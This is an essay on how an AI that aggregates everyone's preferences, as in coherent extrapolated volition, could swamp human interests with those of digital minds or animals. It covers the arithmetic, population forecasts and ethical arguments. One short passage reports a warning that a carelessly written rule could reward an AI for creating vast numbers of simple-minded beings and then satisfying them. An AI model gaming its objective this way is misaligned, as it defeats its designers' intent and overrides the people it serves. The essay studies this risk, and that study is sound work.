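# Numerical swamping of human interests when an AI adds up everyone's preferences

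## How numbers decide the result when everyone's preferences are added up

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. One question in the field, which engineering cannot settle, is what a very powerful AI should aim at if its designers could make it aim at anything. According to one family of answers, the AI should find out what many beings want, combine their preferences, and act on the result, rather than follow a list of goals written by its designers.

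The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, had thought longer and were closer to the people they wish they were. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred decides on box A, Yudkowsky says his volition is for box B. CEV would apply this reasoning to everyone, and to moral as well as factual questions.

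Any such proposal has to specify the extrapolation base, which is the set of beings whose preferences the AI uses. Yudkowsky's base is the humans alive when the AI starts up. There were six billion humans when he wrote, and there are about 8.3 billion now. Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues for a far wider base. His variant, sentientist CEV, includes every sentient being, meaning any that can have good or bad experiences. That covers animals, and it would cover digital minds (minds that run on computers) if any turn out to be sentient.

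If an AI adds up the preferences of other beings as well as those of humans, humans could be a tiny fraction of the population whose wishes steer it. Swamping occurs when humans lose nearly all influence on the combined result because other beings are far more numerous or have far stronger preferences.

### The weighted sum

An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many beings' preferences into one ranking of outcomes for the AI to act on. The simplest serious candidate is a weighted sum:

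W = Σ w_i u_i

Here i runs over the beings in the extrapolation base, u_i measures how well an outcome satisfies being i's preferences, and w_i is the weight by which the rule multiplies them. The AI picks the outcome with the highest W.

Moret uses a list from the researcher Seth Baum of decisions that designers cannot leave to the AI, each of which corresponds to part of the formula. "Standing" determines which beings i ranges over, "measurement" determines how the AI arrives at each u_i, and "aggregation" determines the weights and whether to add at all. Leaving a being out of the base is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, so the choice of base is a choice about weights. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, describes several choices people might make. Some might want equal weight for everyone now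 living, or for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Others might weight people by their current influence in the world, include all humans who have ever lived, or add future generations. The commenter thinks none of these stands out enough to settle the disagreement.

Even "equal weight" is not fully defined until someone puts the different beings' utility functions on a common scale, a step known as normalisation. Multiplying a being's utility function by a thousand changes none of its choices, but it has the same effect on the sum as multiplying the being's weight by a thousand. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1953 that a weighted sum is the best rule under certain assumptions, but that his theorem leaves the weights undetermined. The arithmetic of swamping is easiest to follow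 if we assume for now that this problem has been solved.

Unlike a plain weighted sum, CEV as Yudkowsky described it requires strong agreement before the AI acts, and it counts opposition more than support. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula, and he added in an afterthought that the starting process might or might not contain these rules. Numbers still matter, because coherence rises with each person who agrees and falls with each who disagrees. If a process like this included a trillion others, humans would probably keep some power to block things but lose most of their power to get things done. Even the blocking power is doubtful, since humans could make up far less than 10% of the total. A plain weighted sum has neither rule, so nothing in it limits swamping.

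### Caring about a being and giving it a say

Someone who loves dogs wants dogs to do well, and that wish is part of the person's own u_i. An AI that summed only human preferences would therefore look after dogs to the extent that humans wanted it to, but the dogs would have no term of their own in the sum. If dogs were included in the extrapolation base, their own extrapolated preferences, whatever those turned out to be, would also help to set what the AI aims at.

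According to Arbital, people might owe concern to the welfare of mammals and still regret extrapolating their preferences, which could turn out very strange. In its example, the volitions of other animals outvote the human ones, and the winners choose a world in which they become "God-Emperors" and rule over other animals that suffer. Giving all animals a say would then be bad for the welfare of a great many of them. The example is far-fetched, and Moret thinks the victims' own volitions would count heavily against any such outcome. But counting a being's preferences is still logically distinct from protecting its welfare, because a preference can be about anything and need not match the good of the being that has it, let alone the good of others.

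The distinction also affects who decides how much human comfort is given up for the sake of others. If animals or digital minds count only through human concern, humans decide, and they can stop where they like. Moret objects that they may stop very early, and factory farming gives the objection some force. If the preferences of animals and digital minds are counted directly, no human decision limits how much humans give up. Human interests could still be swamped when only human preferences count, if enough people came to believe on reflection that they ought to hand nearly everything over, though this would be an unusual kind of swamping because humans would have wanted the result.

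### What a small share of the weight buys

Suppose the base contains H humans and N others, all with equal weight. The human share of the total weight is

H / (H + N)

With 8.3 billion humans and a trillion others, the human share is 8.3 / 1,008.3, or about 0.8%. With ten trillion others, it is about 0.08%. The value of a 0.8% share depends on the kind of choice the AI faces and on how quickly each being's gains shrink as it gets more.

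Some choices are indivisible. For example, the AI either leaves the Earth intact or takes it apart for materials, and everyone has to live with the same result. If every being cares equally about such a choice, the sum follows the majority, and humans get nothing for their 0.8% of the weight. To prevail against a trillion others who all want the opposite, each human would have to care roughly 120 times as much as each of the others does. Shulman and Bostrom reach the same conclusion from ordinary democratic principles, which would entitle an enormous supermajority of digital minds to political control. This would include control of the system of property rights, so one indivisible decision could settle many divisible ones.

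The majority decides the result only if it leans one way. If a trillion others split 50.4 to 49.6, their margin is eight billion, and 8.3 billion humans united on the smaller side would reverse the result. If each of the trillion in effect tossed a coin, the typical margin would be only about a million. A large and varied population is therefore much less of a threat to human influence than its size suggests, at least on questions where its members disagree for unrelated reasons. This does not apply to a population of near-identical minds, because it lacks that variety.

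Resources such as energy or land are divisible, so the split that maximizes the sum depends on the shape of the utility functions. Suppose first that utility is linear, so that each extra unit adds as much as the one before. Being i's utility is then u_i = a_i r_i, where r_i is the amount of resources it receives and a_i is how efficiently it turns them into satisfaction. The sum is highest when every unit goes to whoever has the largest a_i. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one. If a month counts the same for either, each unit of energy moved from humans to digital minds raises the total, so the AI maximizes the sum by leaving humans with none. They conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, people ought to transfer all resources to digital minds and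 let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to those minds.

The number of beings, N, does not appear in that calculation. In the linear case, only efficiency determines the result. A single being that converted resources into satisfied preferences slightly more efficiently than others, and had no limit to how much it wanted, would get everything, just as a trillion such beings would.

The result is different if utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of a being's resources adds the same amount of utility. For a fixed total R, Σ log r_i is largest when the next unit of resources would add the same utility whoever received it. Since that unit adds 1/r_i, every being must have the same r_i. Each being therefore gets R / (H + N), and humans together get the fraction H / (H + N). Efficiency doesn't affect these shares, because log(a_i r_i) = log a_i + log r_i, and log a_i is constant.

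So humans, with 0.8% of the weight, get 0.8% of the resources, which may still be a great deal. If the AI's economy were a thousand times the size of today's, humans would each have about eight times what they have now, and they would break even at a growth of roughly 120-fold. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, even 0.01% of an astronomically rich future might seem at least 90% as desirable as all of it. The danger comes before such wealth arrives. They point out that if the population of digital minds grew fast, an equal basic income would fall below what a human needs to stay alive, while a digital mind could still live on it.

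It is unclear how far to rely on the assumption of logarithmic utility. It is a fair guess for food and housing, where each additional unit is worth less than the last. It is a poor guess for wishes about the world at large, such as that there be as many flourishing lives as possible. The commenter on Arbital observes that such wishes almost inevitably conflict, since fulfilling any of them takes resources. If humans have logarithmic utility while the others have linear utility, with each unit adding a, then maximizing the sum gives each human only up to 1/a units, because beyond that point another unit would add less than a. Everything else goes to the others, so the human share stops growing at that limit however rich the world becomes.

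### One enormous being, or very many small ones

Robert Nozick used this arithmetic against utilitarianism in 1974, well before anyone applied it to AI. Utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize total happiness or well-being. Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains more from any resource than others lose by giving it up. If only the total matters, everyone should sacrifice themselves to the monster, which Nozick considered unacceptable. His example is the linear case with a single claimant that is enormously efficient at turning resources into well-being.

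Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, thinks the Utility Monster fails as an objection. For the monster to outweigh all of mankind, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. He argues that nobody can imagine such a life even dimly, and that a case nobody can imagine is no test of a moral principle. He offers a replacement, an outcome he calls Z, in which a vast population has lives that are barely worth living, painless but drab, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes". Each life contains a little that is good, so with enough of them the total exceeds that of ten billion people with an excellent quality of life. If the excellent lives score 100 apiece and the drab ones score 1, more than a trillion drab lives are enough. Z is "another Utility Monster", but people can imagine this one by picturing a dull life and then a great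 many of them.

Parfit's argument is about which examples may test a moral theory, so it offers less reassurance to a designer of AI. A program that maximises W adds up whatever values of u_i it has, whether or not any human can imagine the life that a large value represents. Both monsters therefore matter to an aggregation rule. Shulman and Bostrom replace Nozick's pejorative term "utility monster" with "super-beneficiary", a being superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and they treat population size as one of several ways in which digital minds could gain outsized claims. Parfit had conceded that nobody could in practice produce Z with the world's limited resources, though he regarded this as a merely technical obstacle.

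The shared arithmetic tends to hide that the trillion voters in the indivisible case are a fixed population, while Parfit compares different populations. When the population is fixed, only differences between outcomes count, so a being that is equally content whatever the AI does has no effect on the ranking, however content it is. When populations differ, the level of each life counts as well, because adding a life adds its whole score to the total. An AI that maximises W may therefore have a reason to create beings if its actions can enlarge the base, but it doesn't have this reason if the base is fixed.

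### Where the others come from

The formula makes no distinction between beings according to their origin, but the available remedies differ a good deal.

Some populations that could outweigh humanity may already exist, without anyone having created them to sway the result. Shulman and Bostrom remark that, if tiny minds yield more welfare per unit of resources than large ones, insects may already have a vastly greater total capacity for welfare than humanity. Arbital discusses a still larger group, all the sapient life that a superintelligence might suspect exists elsewhere, and many of these beings could have volitions as alien as a parasitic wasp's. Yudkowsky's preference for a base of living humans would exclude all these populations, along with everyone else who is not a living human.

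Other populations could arise as by-products. Moret describes sentient subroutines, which are parts of an AI's program that have experiences, and detailed research simulations of human history or natural environments, whose inhabitants can suffer. Microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft might, over a very long time, evolve into sentient animals on another planet. Under sentientist CEV, all of these beings would enter the base once they existed, even though no one created them to change the balance of votes.

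Someone might also create beings in order to change the result of an aggregation ("manufactured beings"). Shulman and Bostrom suppose that humans could duplicate themselves at will, and expect that constitutions would soon change to prevent elections from being decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones". The AI could also create such beings itself. Moret warns that a carelessly written rule would reward it for creating great numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and then satisfying those wishes.

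An admission rule, which decides what new beings enter the extrapolation base and when, can deal with clones and subroutines but not with insects, which already exist. Shulman and Bostrom separate the question of whether to create super-beneficiaries from the question of how to treat them once they exist. Someone who thinks morality concerns only those who already exist can answer the two questions quite differently. Before the super-beneficiaries exist, the harm they would do to humans is a reason not to create them. Afterwards, they are among those who already exist, so this view gives no reason to leave them out.

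## How digital minds could come to outnumber humans

Insects already far outnumber humans, but digital minds are the group whose numbers could change most within a few decades. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", which get more welfare than humans do from each unit of resources. They call the case for this possibility fairly robust because only one of the nine has to work. Their claim is about what people could build once technology is mature, not whether or when anyone will build such minds.

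### Copying, living costs and speed

Whichever theory of wellbeing is correct, copying, low living costs and fast thinking matter on almost any view that gives digital minds moral status and takes costs into account when resources are scarce.

A computer can make an exact copy of a program in moments, so the number of digital minds depends mainly on how much hardware there is to run them. If each mind earns more than its hardware costs, the earnings pay for more hardware, and the population can grow exponentially until something else runs short. Thirteen doublings turn one million minds into 8.2 billion, about the number of humans alive today. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, cites an estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading AI chips has been doubling every ten months. At that pace, thirteen doublings would take about eleven years, whereas the human population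 took nearly fifty years to double once, from four billion to eight.

Fast copying would also change what the minds could claim. Shulman and Bostrom expect that competition among ever more digital workers could push wages down to the cost of running one, which may be too little for a human to live on. Owners could delete an outdated mind and replace it at once with a mature copy of the newest version, so a great many minds might live only briefly. If dying young is a serious loss for a being that could have lived long, each of these minds would have a strong claim to resources that extend its life. (Whether an exact copy is a new individual, or the same one running twice, is disputed.)

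Digital minds would also take fewer resources to sustain than humans do. They would need no housing or transport, and they wouldn't fall ill or age. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that sustains one human would sustain 120 digital minds. Digital minds could then match humanity in number while using less than 1% as much energy. If they used as much energy as humanity does, there would be about a trillion of them, and human preferences would make up 0.8% of the total weight.

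The ratio of 120 is only an illustration, but figures in Shiller allow a rough check. He puts world power production at about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, or some 410 watts per person. That would run about two minds per person if each needs 10^15 operations per second, an estimate of what it takes to match the human brain, assuming the peak speed of a recent Nvidia chip and ignoring cooling. It would run about 1,500 if each needs only as much computation as a small language model. The ratio of 120 falls between these two figures, so it is not extravagant, but the number of minds depends heavily on how much computation each one requires.

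Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. A digital mind might then live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Running twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, at least at first, so a subjective year costs about the same at either speed, but a faster mind can use more resources in the same calendar time. A rich human cannot buy a thousand extra years of life per calendar year, but a rich digital mind could, so its gains from extra resources would stay close to linear while a human's level off. When gains are linear, maximizing a weighted sum means giving everything to the most efficient claimant.

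All this assumes that welfare depends on experienced time. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of experts (Caviola and Saad, 2025), reports the possibility that it depends on objective duration instead, in which case running a mind faster adds no welfare. Speed also adds no beings to the extrapolation base, so under equal weights it would give a mind no extra say.

### Routes that depend on what well-being is

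Most of the other routes rely on a particular theory of well-being. Hedonists hold that well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists count goods such as knowledge and friendship, whose value doesn't depend entirely on how the person feels about them.

| Route | What a digital mind could have | Theory of well-being it needs |
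|---|---|---|
| Hedonic skew | Pleasure for much more of its life, without the boredom and tolerance that wear human pleasures down | Hedonism, or another theory that gives pleasure a large role |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures more intense than any a human brain can produce | Hedonism, or another theory that gives pleasure a large role |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wishes that cost almost nothing to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist | Preference theories |
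| Preference strength | Wishes far stronger than a human's, provided there is a common scale for strength | Preference theories |
| Objective goods and flourishing | More knowledge and achievement, deeper friendships, a spotless moral record | Objective-list theories, or theories on which well-being is the exercise of a being's characteristic capacities |
| Mind scale | The size at which each unit of resources yields the most welfare | None in particular, though a theory anchored in human nature may favour human-sized minds |

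The most speculative of these is hedonic range, which Shulman and Bostrom support with an argument from evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproduction as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer wouldn't face that pressure and might build a mind whose pleasures are as intense as the worst human suffering.

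A long list of routes protects well against being wrong about well-being, because at least one route remains open under each popular theory, but it protects less well against other errors. Every route fails if digital minds have no moral status, so the routes' chances of working aren't independent. If they were, and each of the nine routes had a 30% chance, the probability that at least one worked would be 96%. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad gave a median probability of 73% that anyone will ever create a computer system capable of subjective experience. For someone who accepts that figure and thinks that only such experience confers moral status, adding more routes cannot raise the probability that at least one works above 73%.

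The list is also about welfare, whereas an aggregation rule counts preferences, so intense pleasure gives a being more influence only if the being strongly wants that pleasure. Copying and low living costs apply most directly to preference aggregation, because they increase the number of beings counted, whatever those beings feel.

### Why the best size for a mind is probably not ours

Minds could range from ones as simple as an insect's, or even a thermostat's if that counts as a mind, to systems with more computing power than all human brains together. Larger minds take more resources to run and presumably matter more. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether the resources needed or the moral importance grows faster with size.

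Let a mind of a given size cost c and have welfare v. A budget B pays for B/c such minds, with a total welfare of

B × v/c

The best size is therefore the one with the highest ratio of welfare to cost. One simple model is v = c^k, where v is a mind's welfare, c is its cost, k is a constant, and a human-sized mind has v = 1 and c = 1. If k is 0.5, a mind that costs a hundredth as much as a human-sized one has a tenth of the welfare. A hundred of these cost the same as one human-sized mind and have ten times its welfare, so the total is highest with vast numbers of tiny minds. If k is 1.5, a mind that costs a hundred times as much as a human-sized one has a thousand times the welfare. That is ten times what the same money would yield in human-sized minds, so the total is highest with a few giant minds.

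Shulman and Bostrom think it somewhat unlikely that human-sized minds happen to produce the most welfare for their cost, unless well-being is by definition tied to human experience or human nature. They add that even if our size were ideal, our structure would not be. Much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people are just as aware as sighted people and have the same moral status. Shiller makes a similar point about the cerebellum, which holds a large fraction of the brain's neurons but has little to do with having a mind. He suggests that the parts needed for a mind might require a tenth or less of the whole brain's computing power.

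The choice is between many tiny minds and a few giants only if the ratio keeps rising or keeps falling across the whole range of sizes. If it rises and then falls, the best size could be that of a cat, or ten times that of a human. Humans could still be swamped, since a super-beneficiary only has to be more efficient than we are, but the best size affects how that would happen. Tiny minds would swamp humans through their numbers, even if every mind had equal weight, while a few giants could do so only under a rule that gave them extra weight or counted their preferences as stronger.

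### Estimates from demand and from chips

These arguments include no dates or numbers. Shiller, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimates how many digital minds there will be up to 2050. To avoid the question of consciousness, he defines a digital mind as an AI system with several of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable and distinctive personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and grow, and general intelligence. For the first trait, a system only has to appear to have goals. Even an unintelligent system would qualify as a digital mind if it had a coherent personality and learned from interacting with the world.

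A large count under this definition therefore doesn't mean that the systems have preferences that matter morally, or that an aggregation rule would include them. Sentientist CEV would include only the sentient ones, and Yudkowsky's version would include none. Shiller also counts by role, so one model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds.

Shiller first estimates demand. For each of many uses, including virtual friends, robot pets, video-game characters and AI researchers, he guesses when a viable product will appear, how many potential customers it has and how quickly they will adopt it. The medians add up to 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The means for the same years add up to 265 million, 2.5 billion and 12.1 billion, because some unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers. Shiller's summary says there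 could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his abstract gives hundreds of millions for 2050. This discrepancy is small compared with his stated uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

In his other method, he projects the world's total AI computing power from its level in 2025, multiplies it by the fraction that might go to digital minds, and divides by the amount one mind needs. In his moderate scenario, the total is about 3 × 10^25 operations per second in 2050. If 0.1% of that went to minds that each needed as much as a small language model (1.4 × 10^12 operations per second), about 23 billion could run at once. If only 0.01% went to minds that each needed as much as a human brain, about three million could.

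Combining these figures with today's 8.3 billion humans gives the human share if every mind counted equally:

| Estimate for 2050 | Digital minds | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, sum of medians | 1.34 billion | 86% |
| Demand, sum of means | 12.1 billion | 41% |
| Demand, sum of upper limits (97.5th percentiles) | 91.3 billion | 8% |
| Chips, moderate growth, 0.1% of computing power, small minds | 23.2 billion | 26% |
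| Chips, fastest growth, 10% of computing power, small minds | 222 trillion | 0.004% |

On the median estimate, humans would still outnumber digital minds in 2050. If each digital mind needed as much computing power as a human brain, even Shiller's most generous scenario would allow only 311 billion of them, and humans would still make up more than 2% of the total. The human share drops below 1% only if digital minds need far less computing power than a brain and either they use a large fraction of the world's chips or the supply of chips grows very fast.

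Shiller expects demand to be the tighter limit. Most of the minds in his median estimate have social uses, and people want only so many friends and assistants, so these populations grow roughly in step with the human one. Demand for minds used in research and simulations has no such limit. These uses account for much of the gap between the medians and the means, and swamping by 2050 would probably have to come from uses like them. But it is unclear whether an AI that does research needs a personality or stable goals of its own, and companies may prefer to omit them so that their products don't look like slaves. Shiller also notes that his model excludes AI agents that act for themselves and reproduce, which could become very numerous if nobody regulated them.

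### How fast experts expect the total to grow

Caviola and Saad asked instead how quickly digital minds would multiply once the first one existed. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. To count as a digital mind, a system had to be capable of subjective experience and have at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. Respondents were asked how many years it would take for the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of a given number of humans.

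| Number of humans matched | Median answer | Mean answer, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The gap between the columns shows how widely the answers varied. Most respondents expected a very fast rise, while a few expected it to take centuries. The medians include respondents who answered "never", which Caviola and Saad counted as 10,000 years.

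Respondents who expected fast growth pointed out that the computers used to train a digital mind could then run many copies of it, much as a new version of ChatGPT reaches hundreds of millions of users as soon as it is released. Others thought there might be little demand for conscious machines, or that governments would limit their number. People might also hesitate to create a population whose moral weight exceeded humanity's.

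Respondents were also told to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, though their median probability that any digital mind would exist by then was only 40%. As one of them observed, if digital minds arrive that early, they are presumably easy to make, so the assumption favours fast growth. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

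The figure of a trillion digital minds is hard to reconcile with Shiller's projections for chips. One respondent argued that a trillion minds, each with the computing needs of a human brain, would take 10^27 operations per second, and that this much effective computing power may well exist when the first digital mind arrives. That is about thirty times the world's total in 2050 in Shiller's moderate scenario, and about a third of the total in his most optimistic one. Better algorithms could close the gap by reducing the computing power each mind needs. Without them, reaching a trillion by the middle of the century would require extraordinary growth in chips and a willingness to use much of the world's computing power for digital minds.

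A smaller forecast, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, if there are digital people, what will be* (2024), points to far lower numbers. Its 35 forecasters gave a median of about 375,000 digital people five years after artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly an AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. The middle half of the forecast ran from 659 to 377 million. They put a 3.2% chance on a population above 10^16, which is more than a million digital people for every human alive. The low median doesn't directly contradict the survey, because the first digital person might appear years after general intelligence does, leaving little time for growth.

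The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey expected giant minds, those with over a thousand times a human's welfare capacity, to account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind. The most common answer was zero. One reason for these low estimates was that welfare may grow more slowly than computing power, which would make many small minds more efficient than a few large ones. The survey left out minds with much less than human welfare capacity, but one respondent expected these to come first and to multiply so fast that their combined welfare would rival humanity's within a year or two. If an AI gave everyone's preferences equal weight, each of these minds would have as much say as a human.

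## The case for counting every sentient being equally

Suppose a trillion sentient digital minds come to exist, and an AI that adds up everyone's preferences overrides most human wishes as a result. On one view, the AI has done nothing wrong. If the other minds' interests are real, and each matters as much as a similar human interest, humans lose because the others have more at stake in total. Small groups of humans are already in this position. Icelanders make up about 0.005% of humanity, so they would get about that share of the weight in a sum of all human preferences, and few people would call that a fault in the rule.

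### Swamping as a correct result

This view is hardest to accept when someone has created the majority on purpose. A malicious man might learn that an AI is about to carry out CEV and fill a computer with a trillion copies of himself, so that their preferences carry nearly all the weight. A defender of equal counting can reply that the problem lies in the universe and not in CEV. On this view, once nearly every conscious being is a copy of this man, it has become important to give the copies what they want.

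This reply doesn't excuse the man. Bostrom (2001) argues in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* that we ought not to create beings we expect will harm the interests of existing persons. Someone can accept that rule and still think the copies count fully once they exist. The reply is more convincing about the copies' welfare than about their wishes. If a trillion copies are in pain, that is a reason to help them, but if they all want to rule over everyone else, it is much less clear that their number makes the wish worth granting.

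Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, defends part of this view on utilitarian grounds. He sets aside general objections to utilitarianism, such as that it demands too much sacrifice or violates rights. He thinks Nozick's utility monster is special because one individual's interests outweigh those of everyone else combined. Like Parfit, he doubts that anyone can imagine a life good enough to do this, but there seems to be no limit to how much agony a long enough life could contain. Chappell therefore imagines a monster that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment, and a pile of resources that nobody owns. Any portion that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. He thinks giving everything to the monster is "very plausibly correct".

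In a harder version, the monster can get relief only from resources that people already own, and some of those people will die without them. Chappell grants that the utilitarian verdict is much less obvious here, but he still considers it defensible. People who reject it may be showing status quo bias, since the monster suffers only because humans happened to have the resources first.

One explanation Chappell gives for why Nozick's original monster seems so much worse is that benefits appear to matter more the worse off the recipient is. This view, called prioritarianism, limits how far Chappell's case can justify swamping. His case supports putting a trillion digital minds ahead of human comfort if those minds are in agony. But if they are already happy and would use the Earth's resources to become happier still, prioritarianism favours the humans who would be left with nothing.

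People who reject utilitarianism face a milder version of the problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims to state aid and scarce natural resources, even if nobody may take what humans already own. *Humans are utility monsters*, a forum essay, adds that respecting a utility monster is "what most people everywhere have always done". Eating meat is arguably an example, since people often justify it by saying that human lives are richer than animals' lives. Anyone who reasons this way will find it hard to object if a mind with a still richer life applies the same reasoning to humans.

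### Moret's argument for including everyone

Moret's argument starts from the danger of leaving beings out. Designers have to decide who has standing, because an AI can't consult volitions until it has a set of beings to consult. If they tell it to ask humans who should count, they have already decided that humans count and that other beings count only if humans agree.

Moret then imagines a CEV that extrapolates only men, and another that extrapolates only the chief executive of the company building the AI. Either might turn out well, because the men or the executive might decide on reflection to care equally about everyone. Most people would still reject both, because everyone left out would depend on that happening. Moret argues that animals and digital minds are in the same position under ordinary CEV, which extrapolates only humans, and have less reason to expect a good outcome. People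 tend to care more about those who resemble them, and humans have caused farm animals immense suffering for what Moret calls the "almost negligible benefit of taste pleasure". If men had treated women as humans treat farm animals, a CEV of men would look far more dangerous than it does.

The analogy is a good reason not to rely on the kindness of whoever is in the base, but it is less useful for judging what including animals would achieve. Women can say what they want, whereas nobody knows what a squirrel would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Moret admits this, and replies that humans cannot work out their own extrapolated volitions either. But a squirrel would need far more enhancement than a human before it had any views about the future of the universe. The result might therefore depend much more on how the designers chose to enhance the squirrel than on the squirrel itself.

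Since nobody can be sure which beings are sentient, Moret also needs a rule for doubtful cases. He would include any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience because, all else equal, some chance of harm is worse than none. But all else is not equal when beings compete for influence, since each doubtful being included reduces everyone else's share. Suppose ten trillion programs each have a 1% chance of being sentient. At full weight, they would cut the human share to about 0.08%. Weighting each being by its probability of sentience would count the programs as 100 billion beings and leave humans with about 7.7%. But if the programs are all alike, either all of them are sentient or none are. There would then be a 99% chance that more than nine-tenths of the weight belonged to things with no experiences.

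Moret's most important argument concerns s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, which are risks of events that would cause vastly more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. The victims might be wild animals on other planets or minds in simulations, and ordinary CEV would protect them only as far as humans happened to care about them. He thinks non-humans would be more likely to be victims than any humans left out of the base. Digital minds are easy to copy and may suffer without anyone recognising it. Animals and digital minds could also suffer indefinitely without anyone intervening, whereas humans would try to take control of whatever was hurting them, or stop having children.

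Moret expects sentientist CEV would almost certainly end the suffering once the victims were in the base, because he thinks the desire to be free from unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have. This protection would not always require swamping. Suppose the victims together held only 10% of the weight but cared a hundred times as much about ending their agony as humans cared about continuing the simulations. The victims would still win by about eleven to one. The danger of astronomical suffering is therefore a strong reason to give non-humans some weight, but a weaker reason to give each of them as much as a human.

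### Why material and origin make no difference

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, proposes two principles that rule out accepting all this for animals but discounting digital minds because they are machines or because a company built them. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on computer chips. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, the same holds if they came to exist in different ways.

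Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that discounting a mind because it runs on silicon would be like racism, since what a mind is made of matters no more in itself than skin colour does. On origins, they observe that most people no longer believe that moral status depends on bloodline or caste. Even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby.

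These principles forbid the easiest ways of reducing a newcomer's weight. If a digital mind thinks and feels just as a human does, an aggregation rule cannot halve its weight for running on chips or exclude it for being manufactured. Even the malicious man's copies would have the same moral status as a human with the same mind.

The principles don't imply that any computer could be conscious, and they apply only to beings that match in functionality and experience, so other differences can still matter. Shulman and Bostrom remark that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so treating them differently isn't necessarily unfair. Such differences won't necessarily favour humans, since a digital mind with greater needs or a greater capacity to benefit might have the stronger claim.

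Origin can also affect what particular people owe to a being, as parents owe more to their own child than to an identical child elsewhere. This is unlikely to help humans much, since *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* concludes that we would probably owe more moral consideration to human-grade AIs than to human strangers. Shulman and Bostrom consider whether people may favour members of their own communities, as states favour their citizens. But they note that digital minds who worked as assistants or administrators might belong to those communities more fully than strangers far away.

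A general limit on reproduction is easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans in similar circumstances. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, societies would probably restrict how often people did so. If so, a similar restriction on digital minds would not be discrimination.

### Equal concern or an equal say

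Moral status does not obviously entitle a being to a say in decisions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition, under which a being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so there are things we may or may not do to it for its own sake. Babies have full moral status in this sense but cannot vote in any country.

Moret answers with a principle from democratic theory, that everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to have them represented. A very powerful AI could affect every sentient being. The comparison with babies may even support his view, since countries deny them the vote because babies cannot understand the issues, and extrapolation is meant to supply that understanding.

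Even so, this principle supports giving a being a say only in decisions that affect it. Icelanders can accept having little weight in global decisions partly because the rest of the world doesn't decide how they run Iceland. A weighted sum has no such boundary, because it counts all of a being's preferences, including those about how others should live.

A designer could keep equal concern but drop the equal say by having u_i measure only how well being i's own life goes, ignoring being i's wishes about everyone else. Digital minds could no longer outvote humans on how humans live among themselves. They could still end up with nearly all the resources if they used them more efficiently. The designer would also have to tell the AI what makes a life go well, which is the kind of decision CEV is meant to avoid.

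### Whether many small claims can outweigh a grave one

The problem may lie in adding up preferences at all. A long-standing objection to utilitarianism is that it ignores the separateness of persons. Someone may sensibly endure an hour at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache, because they get the benefit themselves. When an AI imposes a loss on one being because others gain more, the being that loses gets nothing in return.

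But digital minds can be separate beings too, so this objection gives humans no special priority. A rule could ignore totals and side with whichever individual has the most at stake. That would prevent swamping by numbers, but the AI would save one human life no matter how many digital minds each suffered a slightly smaller loss as a result. It would also always side with a single super-beneficiary that had more at stake than any human.

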